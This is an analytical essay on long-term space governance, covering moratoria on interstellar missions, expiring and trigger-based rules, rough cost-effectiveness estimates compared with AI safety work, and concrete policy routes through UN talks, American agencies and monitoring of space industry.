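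This makes it important to specify what a moratorium covers. Living people would lose almost nothing from a 50-year ban on interstellar probes, since even a very fast probe would take years to reach the nearest star and decades more to build anything there. They could lose more from a ban on industry in the solar system. MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources for the time being could lower the ceiling on an industrial explosion about a billionfold. He regards this as an advantage, because very fast growth would be destabilizing. The lower ceiling would still be far above today's energy use.

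### The danger of fixing bad rules early

80,000 Hours warns that people who push for space rules now could lock in a worse system than they would have designed later. It considers this a stronger objection to passing laws than to cautious research. An early allocation could give wrong answers to many questions that MacAskill lists as unanswered. These include whether everyone alive should get an equal share, whether future generations or digital people should get one too, how many star systems should remain as nature reserves, and whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly.

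Drafters also tend to focus on whatever is closest. MacAskill points out that the Outer Space Treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though everything else were an afterthought, even though the rest of the solar system contains vastly more resources. In 1967, astronauts were about to go to the Moon. A treaty written in the late 2020s might focus just as much on lunar ice and orbital data centers.

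But waiting can also lock in a bad outcome. According to 80,000 Hours, an uncoordinated free-for-all, in which the most expansionist groups eventually dominate, is a kind of lock-in that is harder to leave than to enter.

The choice depends on how likely governments are to get another chance. Let d be the value of the default in which whoever grabs resources keeps them, e the value of a rule agreed early, and b the value of a better rule agreed later. If governments wait, they have a probability c of still being able to agree on the better rule. Waiting is the better choice if

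c > (e − d) ÷ (b − d)

For example, if the default is worth 20 points, the early rule 50 and the later rule 90, governments should wait if they have more than a 43 percent chance of agreeing later. If the early rule is worth only 25 points, the threshold falls to 7 percent. A moratorium is attractive because it could raise the chance of agreeing later without forcing anyone to choose an allocation now.

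### Missions only by wide consent

The simplest moratorium would apply to other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that international agreements could allow missions beyond the solar system only with a high degree of consensus. They think a clause like this in a new treaty might seem unobjectionable, because space lawyers pay little attention to the issue. MacAskill proposes two versions. One would make travel or ownership claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and the other would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes.

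Delaying expansion would require some exception for science. NASA has launched five spacecraft that are leaving the solar system, including the two Voyagers, and nobody considers them a threat. But a probe carrying a telescope could also carry a small self-replicating payload. Inspectors would have to examine each probe before launch, and its owner might not want rivals to see how it works.

The treaty would also have to define wide consent. If each of the UN's 193 members had an independent 99 percent chance of approving a good proposal, the chance that all of them would approve it is

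0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 14 percent

Requiring unanimity could block a proposal that a two-thirds majority would almost certainly approve, which would risk the permanent ban that Hanson fears. But a low threshold could let a group of countries vote themselves most of the galaxy, and one vote per country would give Tuvalu the same weight as India. The great powers would probably insist on vetoes.

80,000 Hours suggests a further safeguard, which it calls speculative. Agreements could require uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch. If the world later agreed that a settlement should change course, it could then tell the settlement. This could make a hasty launch easier to correct, though a message might take many years to arrive, and a hacker or dictator could also send commands to the probe.

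### Rules that expire

MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a set period unless governments renew them, especially where nobody is yet wise enough to know the right answer. The idea dates back to at least 1789, when Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law naturally expires after 19 years (*Jefferson and Madison Letters*, 2025). Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive when a law was passed would be dead by then.

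According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison replied that the living owe a debt for the improvements they inherit from the dead. Similarly, a company that had spent 15 years building a mine in space under one set of rules could fairly object to losing it when those rules expired, and might never have built it if it had expected that loss.

Twenty years would also be far too long to wait for the first review during an industrial explosion, because an industry that doubled every year would grow about a millionfold in that time. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after people and machines have done a certain amount of computation. For example, a law could last until the world had done 1,000 times as much computing in total as it did in the law's first year. That law would last 1,000 years if computing never grew, about eight years if it grew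 2.5-fold a year, and about four years if it grew tenfold a year. Reviews would come sooner when the world was changing faster, but governments would need a reliable way to measure the world's total computing.

The best-known success is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that the United States quickly secured interim agreements on favorable terms, including 60.1 percent of the votes. In return, it promised to renegotiate them later, and important decisions required more than a simple majority. The first satellite went up in 1965. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

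But the United States had good reason to keep that promise, because an international telephone network is of little use unless other countries join it. A country with self-sufficient factories in the asteroid belt would not need partners in the same way, so Intelsat is a better model for orbital data centers that serve foreign customers than for a Dyson swarm. And the interim period lasted about nine years, long enough for an industry that doubled annually to grow 512-fold.

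What happens after expiry matters as much as the date. If a moratorium lapses and leaves everyone free to take what they can, the strongest country can get its way by refusing to renew. This is roughly what happened to the ban on bombing from balloons. An expiry clause is safer for an allocation, provided that new claims stop when the allocation lapses until governments agree on new terms, because every country would then have a reason to negotiate.

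### If-then agreements and the 1 percent trigger

An if-then agreement sets a rule that takes effect only once a trigger occurs, rather than one that ends early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the trigger could be a space economy 1 percent as large as Earth's or the start of an intelligence explosion.

Elsewhere they propose defining the start of an intelligence explosion as the point when AI has automated 50 percent of the work of machine learning researchers. A treaty that used this definition might be out of date before anyone signed it. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Governments could also argue for years about whether AI had passed the threshold, because "led" doesn't mean "automated" and people had a much larger role in Google's figures.

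The 1 percent trigger looks more objective, but the usual figures put the world more than halfway to it. Stanford University values the space economy at $600 billion in 2024, or about 0.55 percent of that year's world economy of about $110 trillion. Most of this money comes from satellite services, such as communications and navigation, and from the equipment used to receive them. Very little of it involves taking resources from space.

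| What counts as the space economy | Annual value | Share of a $110 trillion world economy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole space economy in 2024 (Stanford University) | $600 billion | 0.55% |
| The private space industry (80,000 Hours) | Just over $300 billion | About 0.3% |
| Government investment in 2024 (Stanford University) | $135 billion | 0.12% |
| Goods made from materials mined beyond Earth | Almost nothing | About 0% |

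Even with the broadest definition of the space economy, it is hard to predict when it will pass 1 percent of the world economy. Stanford says that the space economy is growing about 7 percent a year and could reach $1.8 trillion by 2035. These figures are inconsistent, because 7 percent growth would produce only about $1.26 trillion by then, and $1.8 trillion would require about 10.5 percent. If the world economy grows 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, the space economy would pass 1 percent of it in about 2036 at the faster rate and about 2056 at the slower one.

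Orbital data centers could set off the trigger much sooner. At 2024 values, the space economy was about $500 billion a year short of the threshold. If each gigawatt of computing in orbit adds about $7 billion a year, roughly its cost in Parrack and Moorhouse's $100-per-kilogram case, about 70 gigawatts would close the gap. Their fast scenario has up to 100 gigawatts running by the end of 2030. Restrictions meant for an industrial explosion would then apply to a business that still launches everything from Earth, and governments might suspend them as a nuisance just before they were needed.

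The opposite mistake would be worse. A trigger based on sales could miss the kind of growth that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse, because economic statistics mostly record what people buy and sell. A company whose robots mined asteroids to build more robots might sell nothing for years, adding very little to the official space economy while its industrial capacity kept doubling.

Governments could avoid both mistakes by measuring something physical, such as the mass of material machines process beyond Earth or the power they capture there. One percent of humanity's energy use is roughly 200 gigawatts, while all the satellites now in orbit probably generate a few hundred megawatts. Navigation apps and satellite television could never reach that level, though a very large fleet of data centers could. A limit on processed material would not apply to data centers, as long as companies kept building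 them on Earth.

After a 200-gigawatt trigger, space industry would need about 31 more doublings to capture a millionth of the Sun's output. At one doubling a month, that would take just over two and a half years. Governments would therefore need to write the restrictions, choose who would judge whether the trigger had been met, and ratify the agreement long before industry reached that point. The Moon Agreement, by contrast, left the mining rules to be settled later.

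## How neglected the problem is and how it ranks against others

Hardly anyone is working out which triggers or voting rules governments should adopt. Advocates see this as a reason to join the field, since a newcomer could do useful work that nobody else would do. But a field can also stay small because there is little useful work to do in it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in the effective altruism movement usually compare problems by their importance (or scale), tractability (or solvability) and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' co-founder Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, recommends looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most there. A 2016 article by Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours defines the three terms so that, multiplied together, they give the good that one extra person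 does:

- Importance: good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability: percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

Suppose that solving 1 percent of a problem would save 1,000 lives, that increasing the total effort by 10 percent would achieve this, and that one more person would increase the effort by 0.1 percent. That person would then save 10 lives. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities.

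### Published ratings

In an assessment from early 2020, one author judged long-term space governance to be important, urgent, tractable and neglected. They were most confident about its importance, and acknowledged having no good sense of how hard it would be to get better rules adopted. They didn't claim that the problem mattered more than AI, and thought only a few people should make a career of it. The author later became more skeptical that large-scale space settlement would happen soon.

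80,000 Hours rates space governance as "sometimes recommended". It says the work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top areas. It expects research to make progress but thinks influencing governments will be difficult.

"Sometimes recommended" has been a very broad category. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, it included seven of the ten areas that 80,000 Hours scored in 2016. One was health in poor countries, which 80,000 Hours considered less than a thousandth as promising as reducing risks from AI. The label is therefore weak evidence of how far space governance ranks below the top problems.

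In 2026, 80,000 Hours lists space governance among its "emerging priorities", along with digital minds and several other AI-related problems. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes this group as more speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops. The main list puts the group just below pandemics and above great power conflict and global health, but the website's menu puts all the "core problems" first, including global health. 80,000 Hours also says it is "pretty sure" its exact ordering is wrong in some ways, so the group's position above global health is weak evidence of higher priority.

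MacAskill is more enthusiastic. His *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* includes "deep space governance" among six priorities beyond AI takeover and engineered pandemics. He argues more broadly that improving a future in which humanity survives may be worth more than making survival more likely. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives his example, in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 percent of the value of the best possible future, so the expected value is 8 percent of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10 percent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large.

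This supports work on space governance only if the work can improve the future. MacAskill calls doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his view. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he answers that proposals for governing space expansion might be popular if the relevant people discussed them seriously. Advocates could start by explaining the possible speed of AI progress to experts in space law, which is a small profession. He doesn't say how many experts they would need to persuade, and an expert who agreed would still have to convince a government.

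Moorhouse, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, has since given a less favorable assessment. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he says that space governance should not be "the next big cause" in effective altruism, and agrees that people shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold. He still thinks space is worth investigating, partly because orbital data centers could affect AI development and observation satellites matter for peace. He also expects that some useful policies won't need a treaty.

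### Counting the people

Space governance looks more neglected if one counts only the people who study it for its effects on the long-term future. 80,000 Hours knew of fewer than five such researchers, whose combined work was perhaps equivalent to that of one full-time person. It estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance overall, including academics, corporate strategists and staff at national and international agencies. These counts probably date from February 2022, when 80,000 Hours first published its profile of the subject.

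In a later comment, probably from late 2025, Jordan Stone estimated that the long-term group had 10 to 15 people, or about three full-time equivalents. He was about 90 percent sure he knew of everyone in it. Forethought has since been running a research program on space, so the number may have grown.

The table compares these counts with 80,000 Hours' estimate that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI.

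| Group | People | Increase from one more full-time person |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term space governance, about 2022 | Fewer than 5 (perhaps 1 full-time equivalent) | About 100% |
| Long-term space governance, about 2025 | 10 to 15 (about 3 full-time equivalents) | About 33% |
| All space governance, about 2022 | 400 to 500 | 0.2% to 0.25% |
| Reducing risks from AI, 2026 | Fewer than 10,000 | At least 0.01% |

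Long-term space governance is more than 3,000 times as neglected as AI risk by Stone's narrow count, but space governance is only about 20 to 25 times as neglected by the wider count. The narrow count makes sense for research on questions such as who should own other star systems, which few space lawyers study. The wider count makes more sense for changing a treaty, because everyone else who wants something from the negotiators will compete for their attention.

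The narrow group has also lost people before. Several organizations started in the early 2020s, partly with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed in 2022, many of the people involved reportedly moved to AI safety or to preventing suffering on a very large scale. This suggests that they left valuable work undone only if they moved because the money ran out, rather than because they thought they could do more good elsewhere.

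MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that society will probably invest heavily in preventing extinction because people really don't want to die. In his view, space governance, like the rights of digital minds, lacks this appeal and so might stay neglected. That seems right about distant galaxies, but governments will presumably pay attention to the solar system once a rival starts to profit from it.

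### Whether space governance is a cause at all

One critic within the field thinks that comparing space governance with other causes is a mistake because it is a specialty, like international policy. A space lawyer might help prevent a war, monitor the climate or limit the spread of suffering beyond Earth, but each is a separate problem with its own importance. The critic therefore suggests that people in the field focus on building networks and supporting other causes. The critic presented these ideas as a rough draft and admitted to changing position repeatedly while writing it.

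80,000 Hours had a similar difficulty ranking what it calls "meta" problems, such as improving institutional decision-making, against the problems they were meant to help solve. In 2025 it removed them from its main list for this reason but kept space governance.

That was probably the right choice for the allocation question. If one company took most of the Sun's energy, that would be bad in itself, and no other cause is mainly about preventing it. The criticism fits everyday space governance much better. Satellite rules matter largely because they protect communications, weather forecasts and early warning of attack. Including their benefits under both space governance and great power conflict would count them twice.

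Another critic, who expected to help award commercial research grants related to space, doubted that space governance was among the ten best ways for a talented person to improve human lives. The critic particularly objected to 80,000 Hours ranking it above global health. The critic argued that regulators already know about debris and anti-satellite weapons but lack coordination and enforcement, so more policy papers would achieve little.

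This is a strong objection to writing another general report on debris, but a weaker one to working on long-term questions, because most regulators haven't considered them. Still, a rule about the Sun's energy would be at least as hard to enforce as a rule about debris. Another reader replied that space governance could belong in a good portfolio of causes without being the best one. It might be worth having a few people work on it in case it turns out to matter, even if most people should work on something else.

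### Early work washing out

80,000 Hours warns that later decisions could "wash out" early work. A critic of the 2020 assessment compared early space rules to the treaties the United States made with Native American nations, which the government often kept only until it or its settlers wanted the land badly enough. The critic conceded that the laws of war have some influence even though states sometimes break them.

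National constitutions give a rough idea of how long ambitious rules last. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that only half of them survive for more than 19 years. If space rules disappeared at the same rate, the chance that they would last for t years would be

0.5^(t ÷ 19)

or 58 percent for 15 years and 23 percent for 40 years. Treaties may last longer than constitutions because governments can ignore them without repealing them. However, a treaty that everyone ignores is no use to advocates, and transformative AI could disrupt politics far more than anything in the constitutional record.

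80,000 Hours points out that someone can accept a small chance of very long-lasting effects and still decide that other problems deserve more attention. Advocates can reply that even a short-lived rule might have lasting effects. If it delayed a grab for resources until other countries could respond, it would have succeeded even if governments repealed it the next year.

### If somebody wins on Earth first

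Rules for space would matter much less if an AI, a person or a state had already taken control of Earth. Stone accepts this and says the importance of space governance depends on how often a decisive strategic advantage arises on Earth rather than in space.

He still disagrees with people who would postpone space governance until after advanced AI arrives. Unless AI either causes a catastrophe or solves every political problem, he expects the institutions and military systems in place at the time to carry over, along with control of launch sites and the lunar poles.

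Stone adds that space governance matters more if the intelligence explosion comes nearer 2060 than 2030, because companies might already have large industries on the Moon or asteroids by then. But a later date also gives early rules more time to disappear. If they disappear as quickly as constitutions, their chance of surviving is 58 percent over 15 years but only 23 percent over 40. To make up for this, the chance that the contest reaches space would have to be about two and a half times as high, for example 25 percent instead of 10.

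### What one more researcher might achieve

A rough estimate of the value of one more researcher can combine these doubts. Suppose someone works on long-term space governance for ten years. The expected benefit is

P(contest reaches space) × P(early rules persist) × P(the work changes the rules) × gain from better rules

Each probability assumes the conditions before it hold. The gain is a percentage of the value the future would have by default if people kept control of it. A gain of 100 percent would double that value, which is possible if MacAskill is right that the default future falls far short of the best one. The numbers in the table are guesses that cover a wide range of views.

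| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest reaches space | 3% | 30% | 10 |
| Early rules persist | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| The researcher's work changes the rules | 0.001% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Gain from better rules | 1% | 100% | 100 |
| Expected benefit | 3 in 100 billion | 9 in 10,000 | 30 million |

The high value for the contest reaching space matches Stone's guess that the competition for the Sun will settle about 30 percent of what matters. The range for persistence reflects the mixed record of early treaties and how hard it is to restrain a state that AI has made powerful.

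The estimated chance that a new researcher changes the rules in a way that matters depends on who counts as part of the field. The low value is 0.001 percent, if all 500 people in space governance together have a 0.5 percent chance and the new researcher contributes one five-hundredth of it. The high value is 1 percent, if the few long-term researchers together have a 10 percent chance and the new researcher contributes a tenth of it.

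That factor has by far the widest range. With all four factors at their middle values (the geometric mean of low and high), the expected benefit is about 1 in 6 million. Changing only that factor from low to high raises the benefit from about 1 in 190 million to about 1 in 190,000. Better evidence about whether researchers can influence space law would therefore improve the estimate more than better forecasts of the contest for the Sun would.

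### The same estimate for AI safety

The same calculation applies to AI safety work. Suppose that, without additional work, the chance of an AI disaster that ends human control is between 1 and 30 percent. Doubling the field from 10,000 to 20,000 people for a decade might remove between 1 and 30 percent of that risk, and each added person would contribute a ten-thousandth of the increase.

| Factor | Low | High |
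|---|---|---|
| AI would otherwise cause a disaster | 1% | 30% |
| The benefit of preventing it lasts | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the risk that one more person removes | 0.0001% | 0.003% |
| Gain from keeping control | 100% | 100% |
| Expected benefit | 5 in a billion | 9 in a million |

The middle estimate for AI safety work is about 1 in 5 million, almost the same as for space governance, but the ranges are so wide that this near tie means very little. With the other factors at their middle values, the low estimate of the chance of changing the rules would make AI safety work about 40 times as valuable as space governance. The high estimate would make space governance about 25 times as valuable as AI safety work.

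Averaging over the ranges instead of using their middle values favors space governance. If every value is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the average benefit is about 3 in a million for space governance and 0.5 in a million for AI safety. But this is mostly because the guesses about space governance are more uncertain, and its average depends heavily on a few very optimistic combinations of guesses. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its ranking relies on being relatively open to problems where nobody knows whether the work will help, and that others prefer problems where they can be more confident.

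The estimate for space governance also assumes that any change is an improvement. If there were a 40 percent chance that the researcher's change made the rules worse by as much as it would otherwise improve them, the expected benefit would fall by four-fifths, removing nearly all of space governance's lead in the averages. AI safety work can backfire too, for example by helping companies build more powerful AI sooner.

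For an individual, personal fit could easily matter more than how neglected the problem is or how it ranks against others. 80,000 Hours thinks some people could have 100 times as much impact in a role that suits them better. An experienced space lawyer might reasonably choose space governance even if a typical machine learning researcher should not.

Any advantage space governance has would shrink as the field grew. A hundred newcomers couldn't each add a full percentage point to a 10 percent chance of changing the rules. If a newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field, growing from three full-time researchers to 100 would reduce it about 33-fold. At that size, the next person would do slightly more good in AI safety, even with the high chance of changing the rules.

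## What advocates could do now

Governments are already writing some of the rules that an additional researcher might hope to influence. A UN working group aims to agree on principles for space resources in 2027, and American agencies are deciding how to supervise new kinds of activity in space. Most of the actions advocates could take require few resources, but several could make matters worse.

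### The UN talks on space resources

COPUOS has a working group on the law of using space resources, chaired by the Australian law professor Steven Freeland. In March 2025, he gave members an *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (Freeland, 2025), with a main text and a separate list of other possible provisions. The principles won't be binding, but *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) suggests they may become the foundations of international law on the subject.

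The timetable is short. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the group planned in April 2026 to hold up to six extra meetings before the subcommittee's next session in April 2027, and hoped for consensus by 2027. At the first extra meeting, on September 24, the group published a consolidated draft with fewer alternatives.

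Members have disagreed even about familiar phrases. COPUOS's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* puts brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, around a statement that outer space is "the province of all humankind". The Outer Space Treaty has used nearly the same phrase for the exploration and use of space since 1967.

The provision on whether extracting resources counts as national appropriation, which matters most for large claims, was still in dispute in October 2025. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a proposal that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation, wording also used in the Artemis Accords. An advocate could suggest adding that extraction does become appropriation once its scale prevents others from making comparable use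 of the resource. If states adopted this addition, rivals could cite it against a first mover that later took most of a resource. The addition would also fit MacAskill's advice in Forethought's essay to promote norms for small-scale uses that would still work well at a large scale.

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA 2025) invited contributions from member states and from organizations with permanent observer status, so an outsider has to persuade one of them to submit the text. Drafting it might take a lawyer a few weeks, but earning a delegation's trust could take years. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) decides by consensus, so any one of its more than 100 members can block the addition. The proposal could also backfire if a country that plans to mine responds by demanding a statement that extraction is lawful at any scale, which would leave advocates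 worse off than the current ambiguity does.

Even if advocates get a sentence adopted, it might never become binding. The UN General Assembly adopted five sets of declarations and principles on space between 1963 and 1996. The first became the basis of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but none of the other four became a treaty.

### What remains of the 2027 forecast

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that major new agreements on the use of space were likely by around 2027, and mentioned discussion of drafting a major new treaty within a couple of years. As of December 2026, some agreement in 2027 still looks plausible, but a binding treaty on space resources by then looks very unlikely, because the working group is negotiating recommendations and turning them into a treaty would require another round of talks.

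The other event planned for 2027 is UNISPACE IV, the fourth UN conference on the exploration and peaceful uses of outer space. The last one was in 1999. The *UNISPACE IV Non Paper by the Office for Outer Space Affairs* argued for 2027 because work on sustainability, space resources and lunar activities would come together that year. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* proposed a special session of COPUOS, open to all UN members, and suggested holding it from July 12 to 23, 2027, with space resources on the draft agenda. Italy and Morocco led the early consultations, according to COPUOS's *UNISPACE IV Draft Report Language* (2025). The June 2026 schedule in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) still included informal talks about the conference.

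A conference like this can endorse principles and give COPUOS new work, but it is a poor place to negotiate a treaty from scratch in ten days. The most realistic goal is probably a one-line request in the final document for COPUOS to study very large-scale uses of space resources. That would require a sponsoring government and patient lobbying in Vienna. It might do little harm but also achieve little, because governments often agree to study a problem when they don't want to act on it.

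Recent experience suggests keeping expectations low. In 2022 some advocates saw the UN's planned Summit of the Future as a rare opportunity to influence long-term space governance. At the summit in September 2024, governments agreed to discuss new frameworks for space traffic, debris and resources through COPUOS, which was already discussing these topics.

### Working through the United States

An aerospace engineer argued in a 2022 forum discussion that advocates were paying too much attention to the UN and too little to Washington. American rules are more detailed and forceful than broad international agreements, and American advocates have a better chance of influencing their own government. The engineer noted that the 19 countries that had signed the Artemis Accords by then accounted for 89 percent of the 1,807 objects launched in 2021. Universal treaties would still be useful against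 dangers that a single violator could create, such as a self-replicating probe.

The argument has become stronger since 2022, as SpaceX has extended its lead in launches. But a purely American rule would restrain the most likely first mover only until a later president or Congress changed it. Companies with far more money than the advocates also find Washington easier to influence than the UN.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may already have the most useful power. It reviews private payloads that no other agency regulates, and can block a launch that would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or treaty obligations. Advocates could ask it to publish guidance under which any self-replicating payload would get a full review with the State and Defense Departments, which would not need a new law. However, this review would not cover machines built in space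 from asteroid material, because the FAA reviews payloads before launch.

The Commerce Department could cover that gap with the voluntary certificates it proposed after an August 2025 order from President Trump. Advocates could ask the department to include limits on growth in the certificates, though companies could decline to apply until Congress makes certification compulsory.

Congress could also amend the 2015 law on space resources, which protects miners' property rights only if the miners respect the international obligations of the United States. If governments ever made a binding agreement that extraction on a huge scale counts as appropriation, this condition would help make that rule part of American law.

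Asking for any of this now risks a written refusal from the administration. A 2020 executive order already declares that the United States does not view space as a global commons. Another, from December 2025, calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and for the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. An agency that had never considered self-replicating machinery might decide, under pressure to move quickly, that such machinery needs no special approval.

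Companies also set norms, and 80,000 Hours suggests working inside firms such as SpaceX to steer them away from risky precedents. The aerospace engineer thinks SpaceX might be more open to unusual ideas than most governments, though anyone is unlikely to persuade it not to go to Mars. In 2020, its Starlink customer terms declared Mars a "free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority. The clause cannot override the Outer Space Treaty, but it shows that someone at the company was already thinking about who should govern Mars.

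### Europe and the two lunar programs

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with its main rules to apply from 2030. Advocates could ask the European Parliament and national governments, which decide on the text, to add a reporting requirement for large equipment built in space. The proposal deals mainly with safety, cybersecurity and environmental effects. It would also cover foreign companies that offer space services in the EU, so the requirement could apply to American companies that want European customers. The US government has already objected to the burden the proposal would place on American companies, and adding to that burden could cause a trade dispute.

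Small countries may be easier to approach. 80,000 Hours notes that Luxembourg intended its law on space resources to set a precedent for other countries. A government that wants to set a precedent may welcome a well-drafted proposal, but its companies could move elsewhere if the rule became expensive to follow.

The countries that have signed the Artemis Accords could agree, without negotiating a treaty, to report large-scale extraction. China and Russia have their own lunar program, the International Lunar Research Station, which 80,000 Hours describes as having a rival governance framework. If the Artemis countries alone adopted a new norm, China might see it as an attempt to control access to the Moon. Advocates could instead offer the same short reporting rule to both groups. Neither would have to sign the other's document, and each could see whether the other was complying.

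### A clause about other stars

A narrow version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's clause on missions beyond the solar system might read: "No state shall launch, or allow anyone to launch, self-replicating machinery beyond the solar system without broad international consent." Limiting it to self-replicating machinery would exempt ordinary scientific probes.

The next opportunities to propose the clause are the UN principles and UNISPACE IV, followed by any national law on new space activities. The working group's draft is an awkward place for it, because the draft deals with resource extraction and members already have many other issues to negotiate. A national law would be easier to pass. The United States could adopt the clause first without giving up anything it currently wants to do, and then invite other countries to copy it.

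Drafting the clause would take very few resources, but lawyers sometimes infer that a rule which forbids one thing permits what it leaves out. A company could argue that governments had considered self-replicating machinery and chosen to restrict it only outside the solar system. The drafters should therefore specify that the clause implies nothing about activities within the solar system. An advocate who raises interstellar probes at a meeting on lunar mining also risks losing credibility on other issues.

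### Persuading space lawyers

Space lawyers may be willing to hear that AI could shorten the timetable. 80,000 Hours reports anecdotally that many people in the field are unusually enthusiastic about new ideas.

Space lawyers mostly focus on nearer-term problems. IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium* (2026), a summary from the International Institute of Space Law, focuses on the growing number of satellites and the resulting questions about supervision, debris and liability. In early 2026, the institute also invited members to join a short, intensive project on information-sharing, and it sent the final report to the UN before the April session. A similar project could examine what existing treaties would permit if machines could build a large space industry without people.

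Advocates could begin this at any time, for the cost of a few workshops for lawyers. The lawyers would later advise delegations, agencies and companies, so they might bring a good argument to several negotiations at once. They might also share it with companies that want to know how far they can go without being penalized.

Advocates could easily damage their own case by promising specific dates. A lawyer who hears that a Dyson swarm is coming in the 2030s, and then sees nothing happen, will be harder to persuade next time. Advocates would be safer asking which rules would fail if expansion into space took five years instead of fifty.

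### Norms for self-replicating machinery and solar power

Stone expects the rules for a Dyson swarm to develop from those for asteroid mining, manufacturing in space and space-based solar power. Each step already has some precedent. Nobody made a serious legal objection when Japan's space agency and NASA treated the asteroid samples brought back by Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx as their own, or when the Parker Solar Probe ran on sunlight it collected while orbiting the Sun.

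Licensing agencies could limit how many times machines may copy themselves before the owner needs new permission. If a license allowed ten doublings, a 12-ton seed could grow to about 12,000 tons, and a second license would allow it to reach about 12.6 million tons. Regulators would make two further decisions before the machines could match humanity's present energy use, and four before they could capture a millionth of the Sun's output.

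Self-copying machines would have to stop copying while regulators reviewed an application for a copying license. American law gives the government up to 180 days to decide on a launch license. If a copying license took that long and the machines kept doubling every month, their number would grow 64-fold before the decision. Another safeguard would be to make each machine depend on a part from Earth, such as a chip, so that the owner's government could halt growth by stopping shipments.

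A small drafting change could close a gap in the law on solar collectors. The Registration Convention requires states to register objects launched into orbit or beyond. A collector made in space from asteroid material would not have been launched, so it is unclear whether anyone would have to register it. Governments could extend the duty to objects made in space and ask for each collector's area as well as its orbit. They would probably accept this more readily now, while nobody owns such objects.

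These measures would all add costs for legitimate companies, and a country that refused the limits could grow faster than those that accepted them. The copying rule therefore needs at least the United States and China to adopt it, but the registration rule would be useful even if only some countries did.

### Watching the asteroids and the Sun

Other governments can stop a violator early only if they notice what it is doing. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty already asks states to report the nature, location and results of their activities, but only as far as "feasible and practicable". The IISL's information-sharing project concerned this article, so space lawyers have recently thought about how to make it more useful.

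A voluntary register for the Moon may provide a model. Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Ledger* (2026) describes a proposed international platform for information on lunar objects and activities. Since 2022 the foundation has held more than 200 structured conversations about it with governments, companies, insurers and others. That is a lot of work for a register that would currently list few objects, but extending an existing register to asteroids would be easier than starting one during a race.

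Registers depend on honesty, so governments would also need telescopes. Collectors seen edge-on may be nearly invisible, but the industry around them gives off heat. NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope due to launch by mid-2028, should detect many asteroids about 140 meters across. An asteroid of that size near Earth's distance from the Sun absorbs and re-emits roughly

π × 70² × 1,361 ≈ 21 million watts

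An industry using 200 gigawatts, about 1 percent of humanity's energy use, would give off enough heat to be about as bright in the infrared as an asteroid 14 kilometers across. Astronomers know of only a few asteroids that large near Earth's orbit, so a new object that bright would attract attention unless its owner pointed the radiators away from Earth or worked on the far side of the Sun. A second telescope in a different orbit could watch the far side. NEO Surveyor, NASA's infrared asteroid telescope, costs about $1.2 billion. That is a lot for advocates, but governments would have to pay, and they can easily afford it.

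Monitoring also has risks. A public map of equipment could help an attacker choose targets, and companies might file plans for projects they don't intend to build in order to reserve good locations, as satellite operators do with orbital slots. The register's rules should say that registering a project gives a company no priority over others.

### Research on open questions

80,000 Hours lists questions that researchers could study without anyone's permission. These include whether auctions or sharing would work better for crowded orbits, whether countries will compete to offer the weakest rules, and how quickly self-replicating probes could spread.

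Advocates could test an idea from the aerospace engineer, in which governments would auction licenses for space resources and charge an annual tax based on the winning bid. They would adjust the tax until companies used only a chosen share of the solar system's resources, such as 0.001 percent a year. This could slow expansion while letting companies choose their projects. But if the limit applied to sunlight, 0.001 percent would be ten times the one-millionth share that already worries advocates. A researcher could work out a better limit, which would take less time than correcting a bad one through diplomacy.

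Research costs little more than salaries and rarely forces anyone into a decision. But officials may never read it, so it works best when researchers aim it at a particular negotiation or agency.

### Political limits and the danger of starting a race

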